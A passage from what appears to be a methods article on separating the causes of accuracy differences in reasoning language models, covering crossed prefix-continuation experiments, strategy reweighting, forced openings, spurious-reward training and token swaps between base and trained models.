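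The evidence is much stronger for Gemma than for Qwen3.5-27B, whose 0.8-point difference is about three of the 400 problems. Suppose exactly one of the two continuations was correct on 10% of the problems. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.10 / 400), or 1.6 points, and the 95% margin would be ±3.1 points. Gemma's result would fall just outside that margin and Qwen3.5-27B's well inside it. If that percentage were higher, Gemma's result could also be due to chance.

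Another complication is that Qwen3.5-27B tends to begin its traces by describing the prompt's structure and noting that part of it is irrelevant. Once the plays are removed, those remarks refer to text that is no longer there, which could make the continuation less natural and reduce the benefit of removing the plays.

### Why these tests cannot give a share of the gap

Dividing Gemma's 3.5 points by its original drop of 5.7 does not give the share of the loss explained by worse continuation, because the original drop comes from responses without the added phrase. The resulting 61% is therefore not valid, and neither is the 12% that the same calculation gives for Qwen3.5-27B.

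Of the four crossed scores, the forced check measures only A(1, 1) and A(1, 0), both with an extra sentence. It has no runs that start from traces written without the Shakespeare. Those traces might also improve when the model checks them again. If Gemma's improved to 76% with the extra sentence and no Shakespeare, the gap between the two conditions would be 7.7 points, and the continuation effect would be 45% of it. The split in the other order would still be unknown, because calculating it requires A(0, 1).

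The phrase also changes what the experiment measures. These traces were already complete, so without the phrase nearly the whole accuracy gap would have counted as a prefix effect. The phrase restarts the reasoning, so a continuation effect can occur. The 3.5 points therefore measure how much the Shakespeare text interferes with rechecking a finished solution, which may differ from how much it interferes with first solving the problem.

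By contrast, the resampling test adds no phrase and leaves the model free to stop or continue, but it measures stopping instead of accuracy. Stopping doesn't lower accuracy when the model already has the correct answer. To convert the 25-point increase in stopping into an accuracy loss, one would need to know how often the skipped checks would have corrected a wrong answer, minus how often they would have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

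Four sets of runs would fill these gaps:

1. Add the same phrase to traces written without the Shakespeare, and continue them with and without it. This completes the crossed table for rechecked responses.
2. Let the traces cut 64 tokens before the end run to a final answer under both prompts, and grade the answers. This shows whether the change in stopping affects accuracy.
3. Cut traces from both conditions much earlier, for example at 1,000 tokens and just after the first candidate answer, and cross them without adding a phrase. These runs would divide the original accuracy gap at points where much of the reasoning is still to come.
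4. Restart finished traces with different wording, such as a plain line saying that the reasoning continues. This tests whether the result depends on asking for a check.

The third set matters most and need not be expensive. Taking four prefixes per problem from each condition and continuing each one twice under each prompt requires 12,800 continuations for 400 problems. With prefixes cut at 1,000 tokens, these would cost roughly $500 at the prices Rodionov and colleagues list for Qwen3.5-27B, assuming the average continuation length is about halfway between the normal lengths under the two prompts.

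*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) includes a control for the effect of an inserted phrase. A small reasoning model continued from 90 points where it already had the correct answer, both with and without a false correction. The correction began with "Wait, I made an error earlier" and named a wrong answer. The continuations ended correctly 93.6% of the time with the correction and 94.4% without it. The phrase had little effect, but every run started from a correct answer. A request to check again could have a larger effect on the mixture of right and wrong solutions in the Shakespeare experiment, so that experiment needs its own control.

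Even without the missing runs, the results suggest that the two models lose accuracy in different ways. Removing the plays and forcing a check brought Gemma within a point of its normal accuracy but left Qwen3.5-27B more than five points below. Much of Qwen3.5-27B's loss may come from errors already in the trace by its end, perhaps a wrong approach or a wrong answer that the model doesn't reconsider. This doesn't show that the model started with worse approaches, because the errors could have come from how it continued earlier in the trace.

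### Restoring trace length through fine-tuning

If shorter reasoning were the main cause of the lower accuracy, training a model to keep reasoning at its normal length should remove most of the gap. Rodionov and colleagues tried this with Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, an open reasoning model. They took 10% of its original fine-tuning data, added up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated chat to some examples, and trained the model further on this data. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with average reasoning tokens in brackets. In the test, both kinds of added text were 32,000 tokens long, twice the maximum used in training.

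| Model | Problem alone | Shakespeare | Unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 94.5% (2,671) | 91.4% (1,908) | 89.1% (1,611) |
| After the extra training | 96.1% (2,869) | 93.8% (2,806) | 89.8% (2,606) |

After the extra training, the traces recovered most of their lost length, but most of the accuracy loss remained. Before the training, putting Shakespeare in the prompt shortened the traces by 29% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Afterwards it shortened them by only 2%, but accuracy still fell by 2.3 points. With unrelated chat in the prompt, the reduction in length shrank from 40% to 9%, while the accuracy loss grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points.

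The gaps are small, though. A single run on all 500 problems would give accuracies in multiples of 0.2 points, and several of the reported accuracies aren't. All of them match whole numbers of correct answers out of 128, which was probably the sample size. If so, the Shakespeare gap shrank from four problems to three, and the chat gap grew from seven to eight.

The result still gives reason to doubt that lost length is the whole explanation. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that a model can easily learn to imitate the look of long reasoning without reasoning as effectively. But fine-tuning changed the model, and the fine-tuned model wrote its own text under each prompt, so the remaining gap could come from worse openings, worse continuations, or both.

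### Comparing responses at equal length

Another way to deal with length is to compare two conditions after the same number of tokens. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, did this for prompts and settings that shorten reasoning. They ran each question separately under both conditions. At a chosen token count, they used the final answer from any run that had already finished. For the rest, they closed the reasoning and took the model's most probable answer letter.

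This shows which condition has the better answer after, say, 512 tokens. The model writes its own reasoning from the first token in each run, so the text isn't held fixed. In the Shakespeare experiment, this could show whether the model's answers are already worse at 5,000 tokens or become worse only later, but not whether the worse answers came from different openings or from different continuations of the same openings.

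Including a token limit in the prompt shortened Qwen3-14B's typical traces by 12–17%. At equal token counts, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and between −0.9 and +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. The prompt mostly made the model stop sooner and did not consistently improve its answers at a given token count.

An instruction to reason concisely and reach a usable answer quickly had a larger effect. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions with eight runs each, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from runs finishing earlier, since 36.4% had finished by 512 tokens, compared with 20.3% without the instruction. By 2,048 tokens, the gain had shrunk to 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +2.4.

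Carlon and colleagues also looked at the 2,476 pairs in which neither run had finished at 512 tokens. The concise runs were 4.0 points more accurate when each run kept its own prompt for the forced answer, and 2.7 points more accurate when both used the ordinary prompt and the same neutral closing text. The reasoning text was the same in both tests, so about a third of the 4.0 points came from the prompt and closing words at the moment of answering, and the rest was associated with the reasoning text. However, this group leaves out every pair in which either run had finished, and the instruction affects which runs finish by then.

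The built-in effort setting in OpenAI's gpt-oss models had a much larger effect. Carlon and colleagues compared each completed low- or medium-effort trace with a high-effort trace cut to the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate across two models, two benchmarks and two settings. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, the completed low-effort traces scored 75.5% and the shortened high-effort traces scored 49.2%.

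The comparison sets a finished solution against an unfinished one, so it doesn't show that lower effort produces better reasoning token for token. At a fixed 512 tokens, pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to the accuracy difference, while pairs in which neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2. High effort could still reach higher accuracy when the model had time to finish.

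Two smaller checks in the same work do hold the text fixed. In one, Carlon and colleagues had the model answer immediately and changed only the prompt or effort setting. Accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +2.1 points. Like any test that forces an immediate answer, this check would miss an effect on further reasoning.

The other check allowed more reasoning. Carlon and colleagues took Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in wrong answers, kept the first 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, and let the model continue with the remaining token budget either hidden or stated in the prompt. The largest difference was on GPQA Diamond after 2,048 tokens, where the model recovered the correct answer from 33.9% of the prefixes with the budget hidden and 27.7% with it stated, a difference of about seven of the 112 prefixes. In the other five comparisons, the two rates were within about three points. These runs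 use the fixed-prefix design, but only on failed responses, so they measure only how stating the budget affects recovery.

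## Estimating how much strategy frequency explains

The crossed scores can show that an accuracy gap comes from different prefixes, but not how the prefixes differ. One possible difference is strategy frequency, the share of responses to a given problem that use a given strategy. Kitagawa's method can use ordinary finished responses to estimate how much of the gap comes from differences in strategy frequency, but the estimate is easy to get wrong because models choose different strategies for different problems.

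### Labelling responses and reweighting

1. Define a few strategies, including "other", and write a rule that assigns every response to exactly one.
2. Check the rule against labels from people who can't see the condition or whether the answer was right.
3. Sample many responses to each problem under both conditions, and calculate each strategy's frequency and accuracy separately for every problem.
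4. Combine the frequencies from one condition with the accuracies from the other.

Let w_i(s | x) be the frequency of strategy s on problem x under condition i, and a_i(s | x) the accuracy of those responses. The accuracy gap is then the sum of two parts:

frequency part = average over x of Σ_s [w_1(s | x) − w_0(s | x)] · a_0(s | x)

remainder = average over x of Σ_s w_1(s | x) · [a_1(s | x) − a_0(s | x)]

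This applies Kitagawa's method within each problem, and the choice of ordering matters here too.

The rule should record the first strategy the model carries out. If the model tries algebra, gets stuck and lists cases instead, a rule based on the last method would count the response as listing. The measured accuracy of listing would then include attempts where algebra failed.

Some strategies can be found with a text search. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) searched for the string "python" to find responses that reason in code. When a text search isn't enough, a judge can label the responses. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had GPT-4o mark responses in which the model changed its approach partway. On the MATH-500 problems, kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.79 between GPT-4o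 and the majority of human labellers, and about 0.73 between GPT-4o's labels under differently worded instructions.

Even modest labelling errors can make the estimated frequency part much too small. Suppose two strategies are equally common under condition 0 and the rule mislabels a random 10% of responses. The measured change in frequency and the measured difference in accuracy between the strategies are then each 80% of their true values. The frequency part is the product of the two, so its estimate is 64% of the true value. The experimenter should also check the labels in each condition separately, because a condition that changes only the model's wording could look like a change of strategy.

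Estimating the accuracy of a rare strategy requires many samples. A strategy used in 5% of responses appears about seven times in 144 responses, and if its accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 19 points. If the strategy never appears on a problem under condition 0, the samples provide no estimate of a_0 for that problem. Its average accuracy on other problems can be a poor substitute because those problems may be easier or harder.

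### Why accuracy by strategy is not the effect of using it

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. The model solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, whichever strategy it uses. It enumerates cases in 20% of its attempts at easy problems and 80% of its attempts at hard ones, and otherwise uses algebra. The accuracies by strategy are

enumeration: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

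algebra: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

Enumeration looks 36 points worse, although neither strategy affects success. If a new prompt raised the frequency of enumeration by 10 points on every problem, reweighting these pooled figures would predict a 3.6-point drop in accuracy. Reweighting within each problem would correctly predict no change.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's data show a bias of this kind. They collected 320,000 responses to MATH-500 problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 20 points during reinforcement learning and four temperatures. The model changed its approach partway through 2.6% of the responses, and these were correct 14.4% of the time, 18.35 points less often than the rest. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave each problem its own baseline in a regression, which also controlled for temperature, the difference shrank to 8.3 points. So more than half of the raw gap probably arose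 because the model changed approach more often on problems it tended to get wrong anyway. On cryptic crossword clues, changes of approach looked helpful by 10.5 points, but the adjusted difference was 3.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The remaining 8.3 points on maths may not be the effect of changing approach either. A model is more likely to change approach when an attempt is going badly, and some attempts at the same problem go worse than others. Per-problem reweighting can't remove this bias because the labels don't record how the attempt was going when the model changed approach or continued.

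### Forced openings

A forced opening is a short prefix that commits the model to a strategy, such as "Let me list the cases one by one." The experimenter assigns openings to attempts at random, so attempts with different openings don't differ systematically in difficulty or in how well they were going. In the example above, both openings would lead to 60% accuracy, which correctly shows that the choice doesn't matter.

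This also makes the model use strategies on problems where it would never have chosen them. If enumeration is hopeless on problems with millions of cases, forcing it there lowers enumeration's average accuracy. As in Pearl's aspirin example, this is irrelevant to the gap if the model never enumerates on those problems under either condition. The experimenter should therefore estimate forced accuracy for each problem and substitute it for a_0(s | x) in the frequency part. Problems on which the strategy's frequency doesn't change then contribute nothing to that part.

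The model may also abandon the strategy that the opening starts. The experimenter should measure how often it complies by applying the same labelling rule to what it does after the opening. Dropping the responses that didn't comply would bring back the original bias, since a model may stop enumerating precisely when there are too many cases.

It is better to keep every response and divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in use. Suppose the model enumerates in 90% of attempts after an enumeration opening and 20% after an algebra opening, with accuracies of 55% and 62%. The effect of enumerating is then

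(55 − 62) / (0.90 − 0.20) = −10 points

This estimate applies to the attempts whose strategy depends on the opening. It assumes that the openings affect accuracy only through the choice of strategy, and that neither opening pushes some attempts towards the opposite strategy. A clumsy opening could break the first assumption by making the model write worse algebra. It helps to try several wordings and to use openings that the model wrote on that problem.

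Forced and freely chosen uses of a strategy can also differ because a free choice may depend on what the model has already worked out. For example, the model may enumerate after finding that there are only six cases, but an opening that forces enumeration at the very start comes before that step. Letting the model set up the problem before forcing the method preserves more of that information.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* forced small models, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of larger ones, to start their responses with fixed openings. Openings such as "Okay" led the models to check their work. Accuracy on maths benchmarks varied by up to 20% depending on the opening, and response length varied by a factor of up to 5.8.

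The effect depended on the task. For sums in base 7, the models mostly reasoned straight through by default, and openings that prompted checking raised performance by up to 60%. In one example, a model gave 66 + 50 in base 7 as 116, but after "Okay" it found the correct answer, 146. On questions about capital cities, the same opening lowered performance. A model that began with "The" named Athens as the capital of Greece, but after "Okay" it reasoned its way to Thessaloniki. These results suggest that the models' default style suited neither task, so *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* gives little reason to report one average effect of checking. The openings changed length and wording as well as checking, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one of these.

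d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried to trigger a change of approach, too. After the model had finished a response, they queried it again under the same settings with an added instruction to reconsider, step by step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. On crosswords, the gain was only 0.45 points.

The model changes its approach spontaneously mostly in attempts that are already likely to fail, whereas the experimenters asked for reconsideration after every attempt. The triggered version also gave the model a second pass, with more tokens to use. The results therefore don't show that spontaneous changes do harm or that triggered ones do good. A fair comparison would need a second pass without the instruction to reconsider, and a count of how often the model changed its approach with and without that instruction.

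### Code and language in Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems in ordinary language and others by writing Python, which they have no means of running. Nguyen, La and colleagues described each model's responses to a problem as a mixture:

π(y | x) = α(x) · π_code(y | x) + (1 − α(x)) · π_lang(y | x)

Here y is a response and α(x) is the frequency of code on problem x. They sampled 144 responses per problem, estimated each strategy's accuracy on that problem, and averaged over problems. This weights every problem equally for both strategies, so it avoids the error in the enumeration example as long as both strategies appear on every problem.

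During reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the models switched almost entirely to language. Before training, language had been more accurate than code on MATH-500 and the AIME competitions, but less accurate on Minerva, another set of quantitative problems. Nguyen, La and colleagues hypothesize that this switch explains why results improved on MATH-500 and AIME but worsened on Minerva.

The loss on Minerva was in coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. With 256 attempts, coverage fell from 70.7% to 65.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while accuracy on a single attempt rose from 16.8% to 24.0%. If language was the weaker strategy there, the change in strategy frequency would have lowered single-attempt accuracy, and improvement within one or both strategies would have to account for more than the full 7.2-point gain.

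Coverage is much more sensitive than accuracy to the loss of a strategy. Suppose a model can solve a certain problem only by writing code, which works 5% of the time. If the model uses code in half its attempts, it solves the problem 2.5% of the time, and 256 attempts almost certainly include a success. If it uses code in only 0.1% of attempts, accuracy drops by just 2.5 points, but the chance of any success in 256 attempts falls to about 1%.

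### Gains from random rewards

Strategy frequency is also one proposed explanation for why training with random scores can raise accuracy. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random scores raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct scores.

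"Spurious Rewards" attributes the 21.4-point accuracy gain to code. With uninformative rewards, the share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a 25-point rise in the frequency of code would add 0.25 × 32.9, or 8.2 points of accuracy, and that a complete switch to code would add only 11.5. Roughly half of the gain, or more, would therefore have to come from something else, such as higher accuracy within each strategy.

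That calculation pools all the problems, so its estimate could be too high or too low. Nguyen, La and colleagues found language more accurate than code on the same benchmark, so the 32.9-point difference may not be a causal effect. Part of the disagreement may come from pooling responses instead of averaging over problems, and part from differences in model size or prompts.

Random scores carry no information about which strategy is better, so the account must also explain why code became more common. According to *Spurious Rewards*, the cause is a rule called clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.02 earns no further reward past 0.024, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08 because probabilities stop at 1. This can favour whatever the model already does often. *Exploration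 vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, summarises the evidence from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The 2025 paper also tested inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers. On a newer benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

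*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by switching to code would also meet that definition.

Contamination doesn't seem to fully explain why random rewards can improve accuracy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that random rewards work when the model is already good at the task, which they measure by whether any of several attempts succeeds. On a set of puzzles with newly defined operations, Qwen2.5-7B never reproduced the missing part of a problem, yet random rewards raised its accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6%, and correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. On a broader set of reasoning tasks where the model was weaker, random rewards lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 32.7%.

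The starting accuracy may also have been too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that reported gains in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training.

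Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Forced openings would help narrow the possible explanations. If code frequency is the main cause, making the untrained model begin with Python should recover much of the gain, and making the trained model begin in natural language should remove much of it. If the accuracy gap between the models stays the same after both openings, training has changed something other than the choice between code and natural language.

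### Matching strategies to problems

A strategy's overall frequency can stay constant while the model becomes much better at choosing when to use it. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this in *Select and Improve* by teaching a model its strategies, so they knew in advance which strategies to look for. Their problems used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed, which kept the model from relying on ordinary arithmetic it already knew.

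In an evaluation problem, the model is given a number and applies a list of steps to it. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and must find the starting number. Forward reasoning follows the steps in order, and backward reasoning undoes them from the end. Either can solve both kinds of problem, but forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions, or a random mixture of the two, to problems with two to five steps.

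All three models reached about 80% on problems of that length. After reinforcement learning on harder problems with six to nine steps, the mixed model scored at least 95% on those problems, while the forward and backward models levelled off at about 60% and 50%. Comparing 80% with 95% understates the mixed model's improvement because the second figure is for harder problems, so the next table gives accuracy on six-to-nine-step problems throughout.

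| Strategies taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Training on short problems helped only the mixed model, which had two strategies to choose from and gained 13 points. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute this gain to selection, meaning that the model learned which strategy suits which problem. Training on long problems also improved the strategies themselves. For instance, the backward model's accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. The mixed model's selection was complete after about 40 training steps, but its accuracy kept rising well after that.

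They call selection the main driver. The single-strategy models allow a rough check, if one assumes that the mixed model was as good at each strategy as the model that learned only that one. Counting both kinds of problem equally gives these accuracies:

| | Strategy chosen at random | Best strategy always chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Skill before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 68.0% |
| Skill after reinforcement learning | 54.5% | 97.7% |

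Selection adds 28 of the 58 points if it comes first and 43 if it comes second, so it explains about half to three-quarters of the gain. The interaction is large because choosing backward reasoning for an inversion problem helps much more once the model is good at backward reasoning. The assumption holds only approximately, since the mixed model started at 47.0%, not 39.7%.

In this calculation, forward reasoning has a frequency of 50% both before and after training. Reweighting by overall frequency would therefore credit selection with nothing. For two strategies, the frequency part splits as follows:

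frequency part = average(Δw) × average(d) + covariance(Δw, d)

Δw(x) is the change in the first strategy's frequency on problem x, and d(x) is how much more accurate that strategy is than the other on x under condition 0. The first term is the effect of changing the frequency by the same amount on every problem. The covariance measures selection, and is positive when a strategy becomes more common on the problems where it works best. Here the first term is zero, and the covariance accounts for all 28 points.

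Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained mixed models on sets in which 75% or 90% of the problems were evaluation problems. The share of forward reasoning rose to match, and accuracy was nearly perfect in every case. A general preference for forward reasoning would not explain the accuracy on the 90% set, because a model that used forward reasoning on a random 90% of those problems would score only about 83%, even with the improved skills in the table.

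Overall frequency can also hide the opposite change, in which a model arbitrarily settles on one strategy for each problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* fine-tuned models on school maths solutions, half in code and half in language. When each training problem appeared in only one style, the models used almost all code on some test problems and almost all language on others. When each training problem appeared in both styles, with the same overall share of each, the models kept using a mixture on individual problems and lost much less coverage.

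### When training creates a new strategy

Reweighting assumes that the strategies exist under both conditions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which this assumption fails. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose step-by-step solutions often exceeded the token limit, rewarding only properly formatted solutions that ended in the right symbol.

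The trained model learned to merge several rules into one valid step. For example, given rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". On the two hardest of five levels, the original model solved no problems even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model solved them reliably within 16. Reweighting the original model's observed solutions could not have predicted this improvement, because none of its solutions at those levels were correct.

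Whether the gain counts as a change in strategy frequency depends on how the strategies are labelled. If every shortening of the string counts as one strategy, the model improved within that strategy. If merged steps have their own label, their frequency rose from almost zero, and their accuracy under condition 0 is unknown. Abdulsalam and colleagues could label merged steps separately because they could check every step against the known rules. With ordinary maths solutions, a coarse label such as "algebra" could hide the same kind of change, and reweighting would count all of it in the remainder.

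## Comparing a base model with its trained version, or two different models

The crossed design works the same way when the two conditions are different models, but the continuation effect is harder to interpret because two models differ in many more ways than one model does under two prompts.

### What the continuation effect includes

In both mixed scores, one model continues a prefix that the other wrote, so the prefix is off-policy. Prefixes swapped between two prompts are also off-policy, but the model continuing them is the one that wrote them. With two models, the prefix's notation, wording and typical step length may be unfamiliar to the model continuing it, and any accuracy lost for that reason affects the mixed scores. Some models can also distinguish another model's prefix from their own text, which is a separate problem for the method.

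The continuation effect also includes differences in skill. A stronger model may do better from the same prefix because of better knowledge, arithmetic or checking, or merely because it finishes within the token limit more often.

*Reasoning Relay* (2025) shows how hard it is to separate skill from style. Gemma-3-1B continued traces written by Gemma-3-4B on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes, and scored 41.76% from the 25% cut and 55.26% from the 75% cut. Llama-3.1-8B, also continuing traces from Gemma-3-4B, scored 43.60% and 63.80%. The paper concludes that compatibility of architecture and style matters most for success. These figures don't support that conclusion, since the model from the other family did better at both cuts, but they don't refute it, since that model is also much larger. To separate skill from style, one would need each model's accuracy from its own prefixes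 and from a fresh start.

A base model and a version trained from it are the easiest pair to compare because they usually share a tokeniser, so the experimenter can pass the exact tokens between them. For models from different families, the same text may be 1,000 tokens for one and 1,200 for the other. The experimenter should therefore measure the length of every partial response with the same tokeniser and check that neither model runs out of tokens more often than the other.

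### Swapping openings

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) ran the full crossed experiment on Olmo-3-7B and a version trained directly from it with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Source of the opening | Base model continues | Trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained model | 77.7% | 75.1% |

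The accuracy gap between the two models is 33.4 points. Switching from the base model's openings to the trained model's raises accuracy by 36.0 points when the base model continues and by 31.4 when the trained model does. Switching from the base model to the trained model for the continuation lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on the trained model's openings and raises it by 2.0 on the base model's. Whichever switch is made first, the opening accounts for nearly the whole gap.

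The base model's ordinary responses suggest why. Of 2,000 responses, 56% began with a full stop and a single line break, and only 24.8% of those were correct. Many of them went straight to "Answer" or invented another problem. Another 29% began with a full stop and a blank line, nearly always followed by "Okay", and 71.6% of those were correct. On problems where the model produced both blank-line and other openings, the blank-line responses were correct 47 percentage points more often. The opening therefore strongly affects whether the model writes a worked solution at all. The trained model did little better than the base model from a bad opening, so training had not taught it to recover from one.

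"Okay" seems to work because of the model's training data. The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues repeated that stage on a smaller scale with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. When the model was then forced to begin with "Chicken", its accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% under the same forcing when the data was unchanged.

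The result doesn't hold for every model. The best openings raised accuracy by only two to three points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions under the same prompt. With a prompt containing worked examples, the "Okay" opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 18.7% to 15.3%.

The effect of a forced opening also depends on the prompt. A larger Olmo model, already trained with reinforcement learning, gained nothing from a forced opening under its training prompt, where it scored about 90%. Under a different prompt, it scored 54.3% without a forced opening and 92.4% with one. Apparently the model could still do much of what it had learned in training under the second prompt, but it rarely began in a way that led to it.

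### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

The opening explained much less of the gap in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which used a different model and harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed how the untrained model generated its responses and measured how much of the gain each change recovered:

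recovery rate = (accuracy with the change − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

The table shows the main results, each from 16 responses per problem with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

| How the response was generated | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same opening, then the base model's own top token wherever the two models' top choices differ | 14.74% | 51% |
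| The trained model's top token wherever the top choices differ | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

"Alright" is the trained model's usual first word, so the second row is close to A(1, 0) with the cut after one token. That gives a prefix effect of 3.2 points and a continuation effect of 6.1 points. The other ordering is unknown, because it requires the trained model to continue the base model's openings. The 35% is also rough, because forcing "Alright, I" gave an accuracy of only 11.61%, and the base model's own accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated runs.

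For the fourth row, both models read the same text at every step. The base model samples a token as usual unless the two models' most probable next tokens differ, in which case the software inserts the trained model's top token. These replacements made up about 4% of tokens. The recovery rate was 90.5%, with a 95% interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500, the rates for three pairs of models were 106.6%, 88.6% and 86.5%.

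Four percent sounds like very little, but the AIME responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 replacements.

Each replacement uses the trained model's choice of token and also stops the base model from picking at random at a point where it may be unsure. The third row shows the effect of the second change alone, with the base model's own top token inserted under the same rule. This added 1.5 points to the result for "Alright", whereas inserting the trained model's tokens added 5.2. Most of the benefit after the opening therefore came from the trained model's choice of tokens.

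Zhang and colleagues also tested whether simple rules could replace the trained model. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model began a section heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. A similar rule for "Re", as in "Re-examining", gave 4.32%, and both rules together gave 2.29%. Making "Re" more probable without forcing it gave about 8.5%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

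Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The drop in overall accuracy is stronger evidence that the insertions caused errors than the result for those 282 responses, because the rule may have inserted "Wait" repeatedly in responses that were already failing.

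Few of the replacements in the base model's responses were "Wait" or similar words. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, 2.6% of the replacements were opening words, pause words or "Re", and about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

### Why the recovery rates are not shares of a cause

The rates for "Alright" and for token replacement add up to 125.5% because every response in the replacement run also began with "Alright". Subtracting the "Alright" rate from the replacement rate attributes 56% of the gain to the later replacements, but only for responses that already have this opening. The later replacements might help more or less after the base model's own openings, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

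Suppose a model gets a counting problem wrong because it never checks for double counting, and either a different opening or a later "Wait" would prompt the check. Each change alone then recovers the whole accuracy gain, so the two recovery rates add up to 200%, and whichever change is made second adds nothing. If the model needs both changes, neither recovers any of the gain alone. The recovery rate for one change therefore depends on which other changes have already been made.

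The effects of individual replacements can't be added up either, because each inserted token becomes part of the prefix for everything after it and leads the base model to write text it would otherwise have been unlikely to write. Its average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504, though it still sampled 96% of the tokens itself. Without the first replacement, much of the later text would never appear, and the two models would disagree in other places.

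Swaps in both directions show that the number of tokens swapped is a poor guide to their effect. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, swapped tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and trained versions of it wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differed by more than a threshold. Inserting about 38 tokens per response from one trained version raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. Putting about 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy from 26% to 8%, the base model's level, even though the trained model still wrote 95% of the tokens.

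For a more strongly trained version, it took about 280 token swaps to reach its accuracy and 173 to remove its gain. When Meng and colleagues limited the number of swaps per response, accuracy changed gradually as the limit rose, which suggests that the gain didn't depend on a single token.

The design guarantees part of the recovery, because the software takes tokens from the trained model where the two models differ most, and elsewhere the trained model would have produced much the same tokens as the base model. If the threshold were zero, the mixture would be the trained model. The interesting finding is that so few replacements are enough for the recovery.

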